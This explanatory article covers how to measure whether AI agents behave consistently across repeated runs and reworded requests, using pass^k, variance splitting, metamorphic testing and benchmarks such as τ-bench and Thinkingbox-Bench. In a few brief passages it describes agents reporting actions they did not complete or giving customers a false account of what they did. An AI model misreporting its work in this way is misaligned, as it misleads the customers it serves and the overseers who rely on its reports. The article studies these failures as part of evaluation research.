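# Measuring whether AI agents behave consistently when a task is reworded but its meaning stays the same

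## Agents, success rates and changes that keep a task's meaning

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a database query or a payment function, that takes a series of actions to complete a task. Developers and buyers usually compare agents by success rate, the share of attempts that end in a completed task. Because a success rate is an average, it doesn't show whether an agent that completes a task for one user would also complete it for another user who words the same request differently. Researchers have built tests of this since about 2024, drawing on software testing and earlier work on question answering.

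### A request, a run and a result

The example throughout is an invented customer-service request. A customer writes to an airline: "Please cancel booking 4471 and refund the fare to the card I paid with." The agent has a written refund policy and a few tools. It looks up the booking, checks the fare rules, asks the customer to confirm, calls the cancellation tool and then the refund tool, and reports back.

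One complete attempt of this kind is a run. The trajectory is the ordered list of actions in the run, such as look up, check, confirm, cancel, refund. In a second run, the agent may check the fare rules before it looks up the booking, which changes the trajectory but not the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include all the text that the model and its tools produce. Below, a trajectory means the actions alone.

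An agent's model relies on surrounding software, often called a "scaffold" or "harness", to pass its requests to tools and return the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, therefore treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. For agents, the rule cannot rely on what the agent reports having done, because an agent may report a cancellation while the database still lists the booking as active. An end-state check inspects the database to confirm, for example, that booking 4471 is cancelled, that one refund of the right amount went to the right card, and that nothing else changed. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark that simulates retail and airline customer service, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote each task so that company policy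 and the customer's wishes allow only one final state of the database. They compare the actual state with that one and check that the agent's replies include any facts the customer needed. The conversation can otherwise vary freely. They acknowledge that the check can miss policy violations, since an agent that issues a refund without the required confirmation leaves the same database as one that asked first.

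### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, so it has a probability of success on each task. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, a cancellation and a change of travel date, and an agent completes the first in 90% of runs and the second in 50%.

| Task | Success in one run | At least one success in 3 runs | Success in all 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
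| Cancel and refund | 90% | 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% | 0.9³ = 72.9% |
| Change the date | 50% | 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% | 0.5³ = 12.5% |
| Average over tasks | 70% (success rate, or pass@1) | 93.7% (pass@3) | 42.7% (pass^3) |

The success rate, which many papers call pass@1, is the share of single runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k (spoken "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed. Both have to be calculated for each task first and then averaged over tasks. Cubing the overall success rate of 70% would give 34.3%, well below the true pass^3 of 42.7%.

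Pass@k suits tasks where failed attempts can be thrown away, such as writing code that automatic tests then check. It is a poor measure for refunds, because a customer whose wrong booking was cancelled gains nothing from a later correct run. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for tasks like these. Testers estimate it with a counting formula from more than k recorded runs.

An agent's pass@5 and pass^5 can differ widely. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, had a success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

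### Changes that keep the meaning

A meaning-preserving perturbation is a procedure that turns an original task into a variant: a version with different wording, tools or surroundings for which the same result still counts as correct. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, divide what an agent receives into an instruction and an environment, and a perturbation can act on either. For the airline request, the possibilities look like this:

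| Where | Change | Variant of the booking task |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Paraphrase | "I no longer need booking 4471. Call it off and put the fare back on the card I used." |
| Request | Reordering | "I'd like the fare back on the card I paid with. Please cancel booking 4471." |
| Request | Translation | The same request in German |
| Request | Typing errors | "Plaese cancel bokoing 4471 and refnud the fare to the card I paid with." |
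| Surroundings | Tool names | The tool "cancel_booking" becomes "void_reservation" |
| Surroundings | Data format | The database returns "3 November 2026" in place of "2026-11-03" |
| Surroundings | Place of information | The refund policy moves from the agent's instructions to a document it must look up |

Published tests include changes similar to all of these. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), gives "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as requests that an agent should treat alike. It also lists reordered data fields and renamed tool parameters as changes to the agent's surroundings. Raj and colleagues translated instructions into another language and back. In a coding benchmark, they also gave the agent a simulated issue-tracking service, from which it had to retrieve the problem description before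 starting on a fix.

That last change keeps the correct fix the same but can make the task harder, because it adds a step that the agent could get wrong. If success rates fall after such a change, the added work may explain more of the fall than sensitivity to how the task is presented.

Small changes in wording can also change the task. "Cancel my trip" might also include a hotel. If a paraphrase leaves out the request for a refund to the card, a travel voucher becomes an acceptable refund. Any consistency score therefore depends on how carefully the testers checked that their variants mean the same thing.

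### Testing without an answer key

The idea behind these tests comes from software engineering. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes how to find errors in programs whose output is hard to verify. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, a tester has no practical way to confirm that the path is the shortest. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The tester can therefore swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program contains an error, even if nobody knows the right distance. The paths themselves may differ, since several can have the same length. Similarly, an agent given two wordings of the refund request must reach the same end state but may follow a different trajectory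 each time.

A metamorphic relation is a rule of this kind: it states how the correct result should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs. For paraphrases, with f as the system under test, it reads:

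x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁ ⇒ f(x₁) = f(x₂)

In one case, GPT-4 had to judge whether a statement followed from a given sentence. It answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" (the statement follows) for a paraphrase. If the paraphrase keeps the original meaning, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester can report a fault without knowing which answer is wrong.

The method misses errors that occur in both answers, and it raises false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran roughly 560,000 tests on three language models and found a violated relation in 18% of cases on average. They checked 937 of the violations by hand, and only about 60% were real faults. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, attributes the false alarms to the ambiguity of language, because a paraphrase can shift the meaning and two different answers can both be acceptable. He says researchers still need to develop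 relations for systems of agents, among other things.

Consistency is easier to test on agent benchmarks that check the end state, because the original task already has an answer key. Since the reworded task should have the same outcome, the tester can apply that key to both versions and learn whether the results are correct as well as whether they agree. This avoids most of the difficulty of comparing free text, but it does not solve the problem of paraphrases that change the task without anyone noticing.

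### Chance, wording and faulty infrastructure

If the agent cancels booking 4471 correctly when given the original request but fails when given the paraphrase, the wording may be responsible. The failure could also be due to chance or a fault in the test equipment, and the literature does not always distinguish between these causes.

Chance alone can often make an agent succeed under one wording and fail under the other. If it succeeds in 75% of runs under each wording, one run of each will disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. Setting the model's temperature, the parameter that controls random choice between words, to zero does not eliminate this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero on the same 500 tasks in ten identical passes, and it solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them per pass. They attribute the remaining variation to computational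 details such as rounding, parallel processing and the batching of requests. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text, and because everything a model writes affects what it writes next, a tiny early difference can lead to a different plan.

Infrastructure faults are failures of the machines and services that run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that up to 6% of tasks in one set-up failed because of server errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. As the engineers relaxed the memory and processor limits step by step, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points. Some of that rise came because the extra memory let the agent use methods that need more of it, so the limits had also affected what the benchmark measured. The UK government's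 AI Security Institute warns that bugs of this kind can make a pass rate understate what an agent can do, and it increasingly reads the records of runs alongside the scores.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately make tools time out or return errors to test whether the agent recovers, which is a property of the agent. An accidental fault, such as an overloaded server crashing during the paraphrased half of a comparison, only corrupts the result. Sensitivity to wording is a difference in the probability of success between two wordings that persists over many runs under the same technical conditions.

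### What "consistency" means

Authors define "consistency" differently, so two papers can both report a consistency score but measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues apply the term to repeated runs under identical conditions, and use "robustness" for runs under changed conditions, including a tool fault, a new data format or a new phrasing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) follows this usage and places paraphrases, altered data structures and tool failures under robustness. Raj and colleagues use "consistency" for agreement across reworded variants and treat identical repetition as a special case. Yao and colleagues describe pass^k as a measure of both consistency and robustness.

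Two narrower terms avoid the confusion. Run consistency is how much repeated runs of the identical task agree. Variant consistency is how much an agent's results agree across variants of one task, after accounting for run-to-run noise. An agent that always completes the refund when the customer writes in English and always fails when the customer writes in German has perfect run consistency and very poor variant consistency. An agent that succeeds half the time in either language has the lowest possible run consistency, but the language makes no difference to its chances.

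### History: from single answers to series of actions

Research on rewording began with single answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method for testing language software. Its invariance tests, modelled on metamorphic testing, change a name or add a typing error and check that the output stays the same. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) had models complete paraphrased statements of fact and counted the pairs of paraphrases with matching answers. It scored correctness separately, which matters because a baseline that always gave the most common answer was 100% consistent but 23% accurate. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022) extended the pairwise count to free text by judging whether answers had the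 same meaning rather than identical wording. It found no correlation between accuracy and consistency.

Agents complicate this scheme because their outputs are actions, and each action changes the situation the next one starts from. An agent that misreads the paraphrased request may look up the wrong booking and then cancel it without making another mistake. Small effects of wording can also accumulate. Suppose the refund takes five steps, the agent cannot correct an error, and a new phrasing lowers the chance of a correct action at each step from 99% to 95%. The chance of completing the task then falls from about 95% to about 77%. Real agents sometimes notice and undo their mistakes, so the drop may be smaller, but a test that compares only the first response to each wording would miss both the accumulated effects and the corrections.

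## Why an average success rate cannot show consistency

An agent's success rate averages over the tasks in a test, the wordings of each task and the repeated runs of each wording. Agents with very different patterns of success and failure can therefore have the same average, and the difference matters when a customer rewords a request or sends it twice.

### Three agents with the same success rate

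Suppose a test has ten customer-service tasks, and three invented agents each succeed in 60% of runs:

- Agent A always completes the same six tasks and always fails the other four, however the customer words them.
- Agent B has a 60% chance of success in every run, whatever the task or wording.
- Agent C always gives the same result for a given wording, but only 60% of the wordings of each task work. "Cancel booking 4471" might succeed every time and "call off booking 4471" fail every time.

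An airline would handle each agent's failures differently. It could have staff handle the four tasks that agent A fails. It could not predict which refunds agent B would get wrong, but retrying a failed one would often work. Retrying with agent C would fail again unless the customer reworded the request.

A tester might repeat each task five times in one fixed wording and calculate pass^5. Agent A scores 0.6 and agent B scores 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078. Agent C also scores about 0.6, because the chosen wording works every time for about six of the ten tasks. Repeating one wording therefore cannot distinguish agent C from agent A.

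Another tester might run each task once in each of five wordings, picked at random from a large pool. Agents A and B score 0.6 and 0.078 again. Agent C now passes a task only if all five wordings work, which also has a probability of 0.6⁵ = 0.078, so running each wording only once cannot distinguish agent C from agent B.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
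| All five runs succeed, one fixed wording | 0.6 | 0.078 | 0.6 |
| All five runs succeed, five different wordings | 0.6 | 0.078 | 0.078 |

A tester can tell all three agents apart by running each of five wordings of a task five times and putting the 25 results in a grid with one row per wording. Agent A's grid contains only passes or only failures. Agent B's passes and failures are scattered across the grid. Agent C's grid has some rows of only passes and others of only failures.

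Real agents show a mix of these patterns. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports running each of three models three times on the same set of database tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 65 tasks succeeded every time, 28 failed every time and 7 varied, so 93% of tasks gave the same result in all three runs. The figure for DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o was 78–79%. Sonnet 4.5's results roughly fit agent A, but they would fit agent C equally well because the tasks were not reworded between runs. Three runs also miss some of the random variation, because a task with a 90% chance of success gives three identical results 73% of the time.

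### Splitting the variance

The three agents are extreme cases of a general formula. If each run is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, and p̄ is the overall success rate, then the variance of the scores is p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.24 for a success rate of 60%. When the runs are divided into groups, the law of total variance splits this variance into the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups.

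Let q be the probability that a run succeeds for one particular task in one particular wording. Grouping the runs by task and wording gives

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of q + average of q(1 − q)

The last term is run noise, the variation that remains when both task and wording stay fixed. Grouping the wordings by task then splits the variance of q into differences between the tasks' average success rates and differences between wordings of the same task. The full formula is

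p̄(1 − p̄) = variance between tasks + variance between wordings within a task + run noise

| | Between tasks | Between wordings | Run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Agent C | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Agent A always succeeds on six tasks and always fails on four, so all the variance lies between tasks. Agent B has a 0.6 chance of success on every task and wording, so its results vary only by chance from run to run. Agent C also averages 0.6 on every task, but within each task it always succeeds with some wordings and always fails with others.

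The formula also shows why the simpler tests fail. If a tester uses only one wording per task, a failure could mean that the task is hard or that it was badly phrased, so the task and wording terms cannot be separated. Running each wording only once leaves the wording term mixed with run noise, because the tester cannot tell whether the wording or chance caused a failure.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits variance into variance between questions and variance between repeated answers to the same question. It treats prompt formatting as a possible source of variation between answers, but if the tester never changes the format, its effect is included in the variance between questions.

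*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also uses the three-term version. It applied typing errors, added characters, paraphrases and other changes to eight benchmarks of questions and short coding problems. Changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the openly available models tested, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The study ran each version of each question only once, so it presents these figures as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Its calculation treats run noise as negligible when a model's settings are nearly deterministic. This assumption is risky for agents because repeated runs at temperature zero can differ considerably on coding tasks.

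Run noise can be large enough to matter. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in outputs to repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt. In a test with one sample per prompt, some of this variance would look like an effect of the prompt, just as agent B looks like agent C in the rewording test above.

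The wording term has a clear meaning only if the variants are versions of the same task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore requires all variants to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Otherwise the effect of changing the task, such as no longer mentioning the card in a refund request, would count as sensitivity to wording.

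Wording variance also depends on which wordings the testers collect. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, the worst word-level change, such as typing errors, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points across six multiple-choice benchmarks, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 points. An agent's wording variance is therefore specific to the collection of variants tested. Estimates from a few runs also need a correction, because chance alone makes some wordings look better than others.

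### Agreement, outcome consistency and pass^k

Researchers rarely report the variance terms themselves. More often they report scores based on p, the success rate on a single task. Three are common, and for independent runs they are easy to compare:

- Pairwise agreement is the probability that two runs give the same result. Both succeed with probability p² and both fail with probability (1 − p)², so agreement is p² + (1 − p)².
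- Outcome consistency, the score that Rabanser and colleagues use, is (2p − 1)². They divide the variance of the results, p(1 − p), by its largest possible value, 0.25, and subtract the ratio from 1.
- Pass^k is pᵏ.

Pairwise agreement and outcome consistency carry the same information on different scales. Agreement equals 1 − 2p(1 − p) and outcome consistency equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so

agreement = (1 + outcome consistency) / 2

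| Success rate on the task (p) | Pairwise agreement | Outcome consistency | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Papers measure consistency on different scales, which can mislead readers who compare them. For a task with an 80% success rate, one paper could report 68% agreement and another an outcome consistency of 0.36, and both would describe the same behaviour. When each result is either a success or a failure, agreement never falls below 50%, so 68% is closer to the bottom of the range than it looks.

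Agreement and outcome consistency also give a perfect score for consistent failure. An agent that never completes a refund scores 1 on both, and a success rate of 20% gives the same score as one of 80%. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only success, but a low pass^k may come from either low ability or erratic results. Readers need the success rate to interpret any of the three scores.

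### Whether the scores are independent of accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their twelve metrics as "independent of raw accuracy", by which they mean the success rate. For outcome consistency the claim is only partly true. The reported score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so

average outcome consistency ≥ (2p̄ − 1)²

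At a success rate of 60%, this floor is 0.04. Agent B scores 0.04 and agent A scores 1, so almost the whole range is possible. At 95%, the floor is 0.9² = 0.81, and at 99% it is 0.96. If an agent with the same chance of success on every task improves from 60% to 95%, its outcome consistency rises from 0.04 to 0.81, even though its remaining failures are as unpredictable as before. The floor is also 0.81 for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time.

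Subtracting the floor and dividing by the room left above it removes this dependence. With C for average outcome consistency, the adjusted score is

(C − (2p̄ − 1)²) / (1 − (2p̄ − 1)²) = variance of p between tasks / p̄(1 − p̄)

The adjusted score is the share of the total variance that recurs when the tester repeats the tasks. It is 0 for agent B and 1 for agent A, and its range is the same at every success rate between 0 and 100%. In a test with one wording per task, it is also 1 for agent C, because adjusting for accuracy cannot replace testing reworded tasks. The score is unstable when an agent rarely fails, because it then depends on only a few failures.

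Prompt robustness, the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use for rewording, has a different weakness. It compares two averages, dividing the success rate on reworded tasks by the success rate on the originals and capping the result at 1. A high success rate on the originals does not force this ratio up, so it is less tied to accuracy than outcome consistency is. But agent C, which succeeds on 60% of the original wordings and 60% of the new ones, scores a perfect 1 even though many individual tasks change from success to failure or back. The ratio falls below 1 only when rewording harms more tasks than it helps. A tester has to compare the results task by task to detect agent C's inconsistency.

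### The objection that capable agents will be consistent anyway

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in an important way: one may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which developers can identify and repair, while the other fails on different tasks each time. They accept that perfect accuracy would bring perfect consistency, but call this "practically vacuous" because agents remain far from perfect on realistic benchmarks and researchers keep designing harder ones.

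The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because a high success rate sets a floor on outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time is already guaranteed a high consistency score. In one comparison from the database tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also solved more tasks than DeepSeek-3.2 and repeated its results more often. But across the 15 models in the Princeton study, reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy.

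In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into bias, the part that repeats between runs, and variance, the part that changes. They ran each question at least 30 times in most experiments, and they call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, this share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, longer attempts at the same task had less consistent failures than shorter ones, although their average scores were similar.

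Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though the trend was noisy.

The way incoherence is measured may explain part of this pattern. If a model passes a task with probability p and the error is squared, the total error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherent share, which is variance divided by total error, is p. A model that goes from never solving a hard task to sometimes solving it therefore becomes both more capable and more "incoherent". The results are still evidence against the idea that larger models automatically fail more consistently, but the comparison of sizes used questions rather than agent tasks, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

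A high average success rate sets a floor on consistency only for the conditions that went into the average. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time with a benchmark's original phrasings must give fairly repeatable results for those phrasings, but its success rate with other phrasings could be anything. Rabanser and colleagues note that an accurate model can still degrade sharply under small changes to its input. As accuracy rises, separately measuring consistency across repeated runs becomes less informative, but consistency across rewordings still needs its own test.

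Even a small failure rate can matter when an agent handles many requests. If an airline's agent processes 10,000 refunds with a 99% success rate, it will get about 100 wrong, and the airline can prepare for these errors only if they involve a recognisable kind of request.

### The objection that consistency is not always wanted

A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would score high on consistency but be of little use. Similarly, an agent that can reach a result by several routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues agree that the value of consistency depends on the application. They reply that users can reweight the metrics, leave some out, or use them for diagnosis rather than as targets.

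How consistent an agent's trajectory needs to be depends on the user. An auditor may want every refund to follow the same steps, while a programmer may not care in which order an agent edits files. Variety is also separate from quality. A user of the brainstorming tool wants different ideas in each session but still expects every session to follow the instructions. For the airline request, there is little reason to want varied results, because only one final state of the database is correct.

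The reply works less well for tasks that suit pass@k, such as writing code that automatic tests check. Agent B has a 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% chance of solving any such task within five attempts, while Agent A still solves only six of the ten tasks, however often the programmer tries. The less consistent agent is therefore the better choice. Changing the weights allows for this case, but users with different weights will then rank the same agents differently, so an overall reliability score can't be interpreted without its weights.

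### What safety-critical engineering contributes

Another argument for separate tests comes from industries where failures can kill people, because engineers there do not approve a system on its average performance. As Rabanser and colleagues describe, the aviation standard DO-178C requires flight software to behave deterministically, and DO-160 subjects equipment to extreme temperatures, vibration, lightning and electromagnetic interference. In chemical plants, engineers work through possible deviations from normal operation and how each could spread. Limits on failure also depend on its consequences. Aviation, for example, aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

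For agents, repeating an identical task corresponds to the check for deterministic behaviour, and rewording it corresponds to the tests under heat and vibration. A component can perform perfectly at room temperature and fail in the cold, which is a good reason to test repeatability and tolerance of changed conditions separately. The comparison does not justify a particular formula or threshold for agents. It is also imperfect, because an engineer can specify the lowest and highest temperatures a component must withstand, but nobody can list every way to ask for a refund.

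The same gap appears in classical reliability theory. This defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents do not yet fit the definition for three reasons:

- Failure is ambiguous. An agent may refund the right amount but skip the required confirmation.
- The mix of demands is unknown. Users can send requests that no designer listed, so there is no fixed distribution over which to calculate a failure rate.
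- The operating conditions change as developers update the surrounding software and data, and as users change their habits.

They therefore offer their metrics as a practical way to measure behaviour rather than a new definition of reliability. They note that software reliability engineering also began by counting defects, before it had a formal theory.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* is more optimistic about the classical methods. It argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the intended operating conditions and evidence, all for the exact system in use. Engineers can then keep many of their methods if they reinterpret the terms. Where they might measure a machine's exposure in hours, they measure an AI system's in task-hours or tool calls. Retraining a model counts as a repair, and reworded queries can serve as the stress in an accelerated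 test. The evidence is no longer valid when the model, its data or its tools change.

If two components fail independently and each fails 40% of the time, both fail only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so a backup more than halves the risk. This is correct for two copies of agent B, but two copies of agent A fail on the same four tasks, so the backup adds nothing. A second copy of agent C helps only if it receives a different wording. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so their failure rates cannot simply be multiplied.

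The two positions suit different users, so they conflict less than they seem to. An airline with one refund agent can define what counts as a failed refund and test the agent on a sample of real customer messages, in which common phrasings appear more often than rare ones. Agent C's success rate would then be the share of real messages it handles correctly, which might be well above or below 60%. The designers of a public benchmark don't have such messages from every company that might use an agent, so the variance they measure between wordings applies only to the variants they chose.

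## Repeating an unchanged task: τ-bench and its successors

The simplest consistency test gives an agent the same task several times and counts how often every run succeeds. τ-bench brought this method to agents in 2024, and later studies have applied it to newer models, desktop software and longer tasks.

### How τ-bench works

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In the retail tasks, the agent works for an online shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. Seven of its tools change the database, for example by returning delivered items. The other eight look up records, do arithmetic or hand the customer over to a person. A written policy sets the rules. The agent may exchange items from an order only once, for instance, so it has to ask about every item before it starts.

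A language model (GPT-4 in the original study) plays the customer. It follows a hidden instruction about who the customer is and what they want, and it has no access to the agent's tool calls. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money. That preference leaves one correct final state, in which the shop has registered the return and changed nothing else.

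If an instruction left out a detail such as the payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different card each time, which would change the correct final database. To find gaps like this, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved. Some faults remained. When they read 40 failed runs by a GPT-4o agent, they traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. Other researchers later found mistakes in the answer keys.

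### Estimating pass^k from recorded runs

Suppose a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. The estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The tester then averages the result over tasks. Here is an invented example with eight runs per task:

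| Task | Successes in 8 runs | Success rate | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel and refund | 8 | 100% | 56/56 = 100% | 100% |
| Change the date | 6 | 75% | 20/56 = 35.7% | 100% |
| Add a checked bag | 2 | 25% | 0/56 = 0% | 1 − 20/56 = 64.3% |
| Average | | 66.7% | 45.2% | 88.1% |

Eight runs contain 56 groups of three. For the date change, 20 of those groups consist only of successes, so pass^3 is 35.7%.

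Cubing the observed success rate of 75% would give 42.2%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. For example, a task with a true success rate of 50% has a true pass^2 of 25%. With only two runs, the observed success rate is 100% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 0% a quarter of the time, so its square averages 37.5%. The counting formula gives 100% when both runs succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0% otherwise, so it averages the correct 25%.

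The counting formula is less informative for hard tasks because it gives zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. When k is 3, a task with 2 successes gets the same score as a task with none.

### GPT-4o in 2024

GPT-4o had the highest success rates of the twelve models in the original study, with 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks, though these figures are now out of date. Its retail pass^8 was below 25%. An agent with a 61.2% chance of success on every task would have a pass^8 of about 2% (0.612⁸), while one that always completed the same 61.2% of tasks would have a pass^8 of 61.2%. GPT-4o's score was between the two, so it completed some tasks dependably and others only some of the time.

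Each run of a τ-bench task uses the same hidden instruction and starting database, but the model that plays the customer runs at temperature 1 and words its messages differently each time, including the opening request. The agent ran at temperature 0. Yao and colleagues present the varied wording as a strength, because real customers also phrase the same request in different ways.

Each phrasing typically occurs only once, so pass^k cannot separate the effect of wording from chance. The simulated customer can also contribute to a failure. In one run, it accepted the agent's recommendation of a lamp without checking that the lamp had the required features.

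### Current models on Thinkingbox

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, simulates customer service at a shop, a hotel company and a car insurer, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. They score each run by checking its end state, which is necessary because failed runs often look finished. In 81% of about 80,000 failures analysed, the agent had used a tool that changes data and then ended the conversation normally.

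In 30 tasks, a language model also judges the agent's final reply, for example to check whether it kept a hotel's details confidential. In the other 477, an agent can pass even if it gives the customer a false account of what it did.

The table lists the six models with the highest success rates. The last three columns show how many tasks each model completed in all 20 runs, in some of them, or in none.

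| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | All | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 79.09% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 91.12% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 22.00% | 86.79% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 25.36% | 88.56% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 71.01% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 93.89% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

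GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on single-run success but second on pass^20. Its success rate differs from Kimi-K3's by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error, but Astra completed 231 tasks in all 20 runs and Kimi-K3 only 68. Astra also failed 147 tasks in all 20 runs, while Kimi-K3 completed almost every task at least once.

The published standard errors allow a rough estimate of how much of each model's variance lies between tasks. Squaring the standard error and multiplying by 507 gives the variance of the tasks' success rates. This is about 86% of the total variance, p̄(1 − p̄), for Astra and about 50% for Kimi-K3. Both figures are slightly too high because a success rate from 20 runs contains some chance variation. Astra is therefore much closer than Kimi-K3 to the invented agent A, which always completes the same tasks.

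Kimi-K3 therefore suits work where failed attempts can be discarded, and Astra suits refunds and bookings better. Claude Opus 5 would be a better choice than Astra for both, since it also completed more tasks at least once.

The pass^20 column seems to mix two methods. Li and colleagues say they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, the shortcut that overestimates pass^k, because the counting formula gives zero for so many difficult tasks. As a result, Grok-4.3 has a pass^20 of 0.72% although it completed no task in all 20 runs. But the figure for Claude Opus 5 equals 241/507, the result of the counting formula. Counting only tasks with 20 successes gives 47.5% for Opus 5 and 45.6% for Astra. The order stays the same, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty of about four points on either side of each published estimate.

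Some of the variation between runs also comes from outside the agent:

- **The customer.** The opening request is identical in every run, but a language model writes the later messages. Two other models checked 19,390 of these messages and marked 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the marked messages they examined. The rate was 1.7% in conversations with Claude Opus 5 and 10.4% with GPT-5.4, so the agents may not have faced equally reliable customers.
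- **The equipment.** The study counts server errors and other technical faults as failed runs. A single fault is enough to spoil a perfect record of 20.

The customer's wording varies less than in τ-bench. In 39% of the 15,000 conversations that Li and colleagues sampled for the customer check, the customer sent no message after the fixed opening request, so the customer's wording did not vary in those runs.

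### Desktop tasks and the effect of ambiguity

Testers can also use repeated runs to find out why results vary, by changing one condition at a time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. It tested them on OSWorld, a benchmark of jobs such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting. One agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

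For their main comparisons, they ran each task three times under each condition and applied two paired tests, which compare every task with itself.

McNemar's test uses only whether a task succeeded in all three runs. If g tasks gain this status under the new condition and l tasks lose it, the test statistic is

χ² = (g − l)² / (g + l)

With 30 gains and 10 losses, χ² is 400/40 = 10. A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

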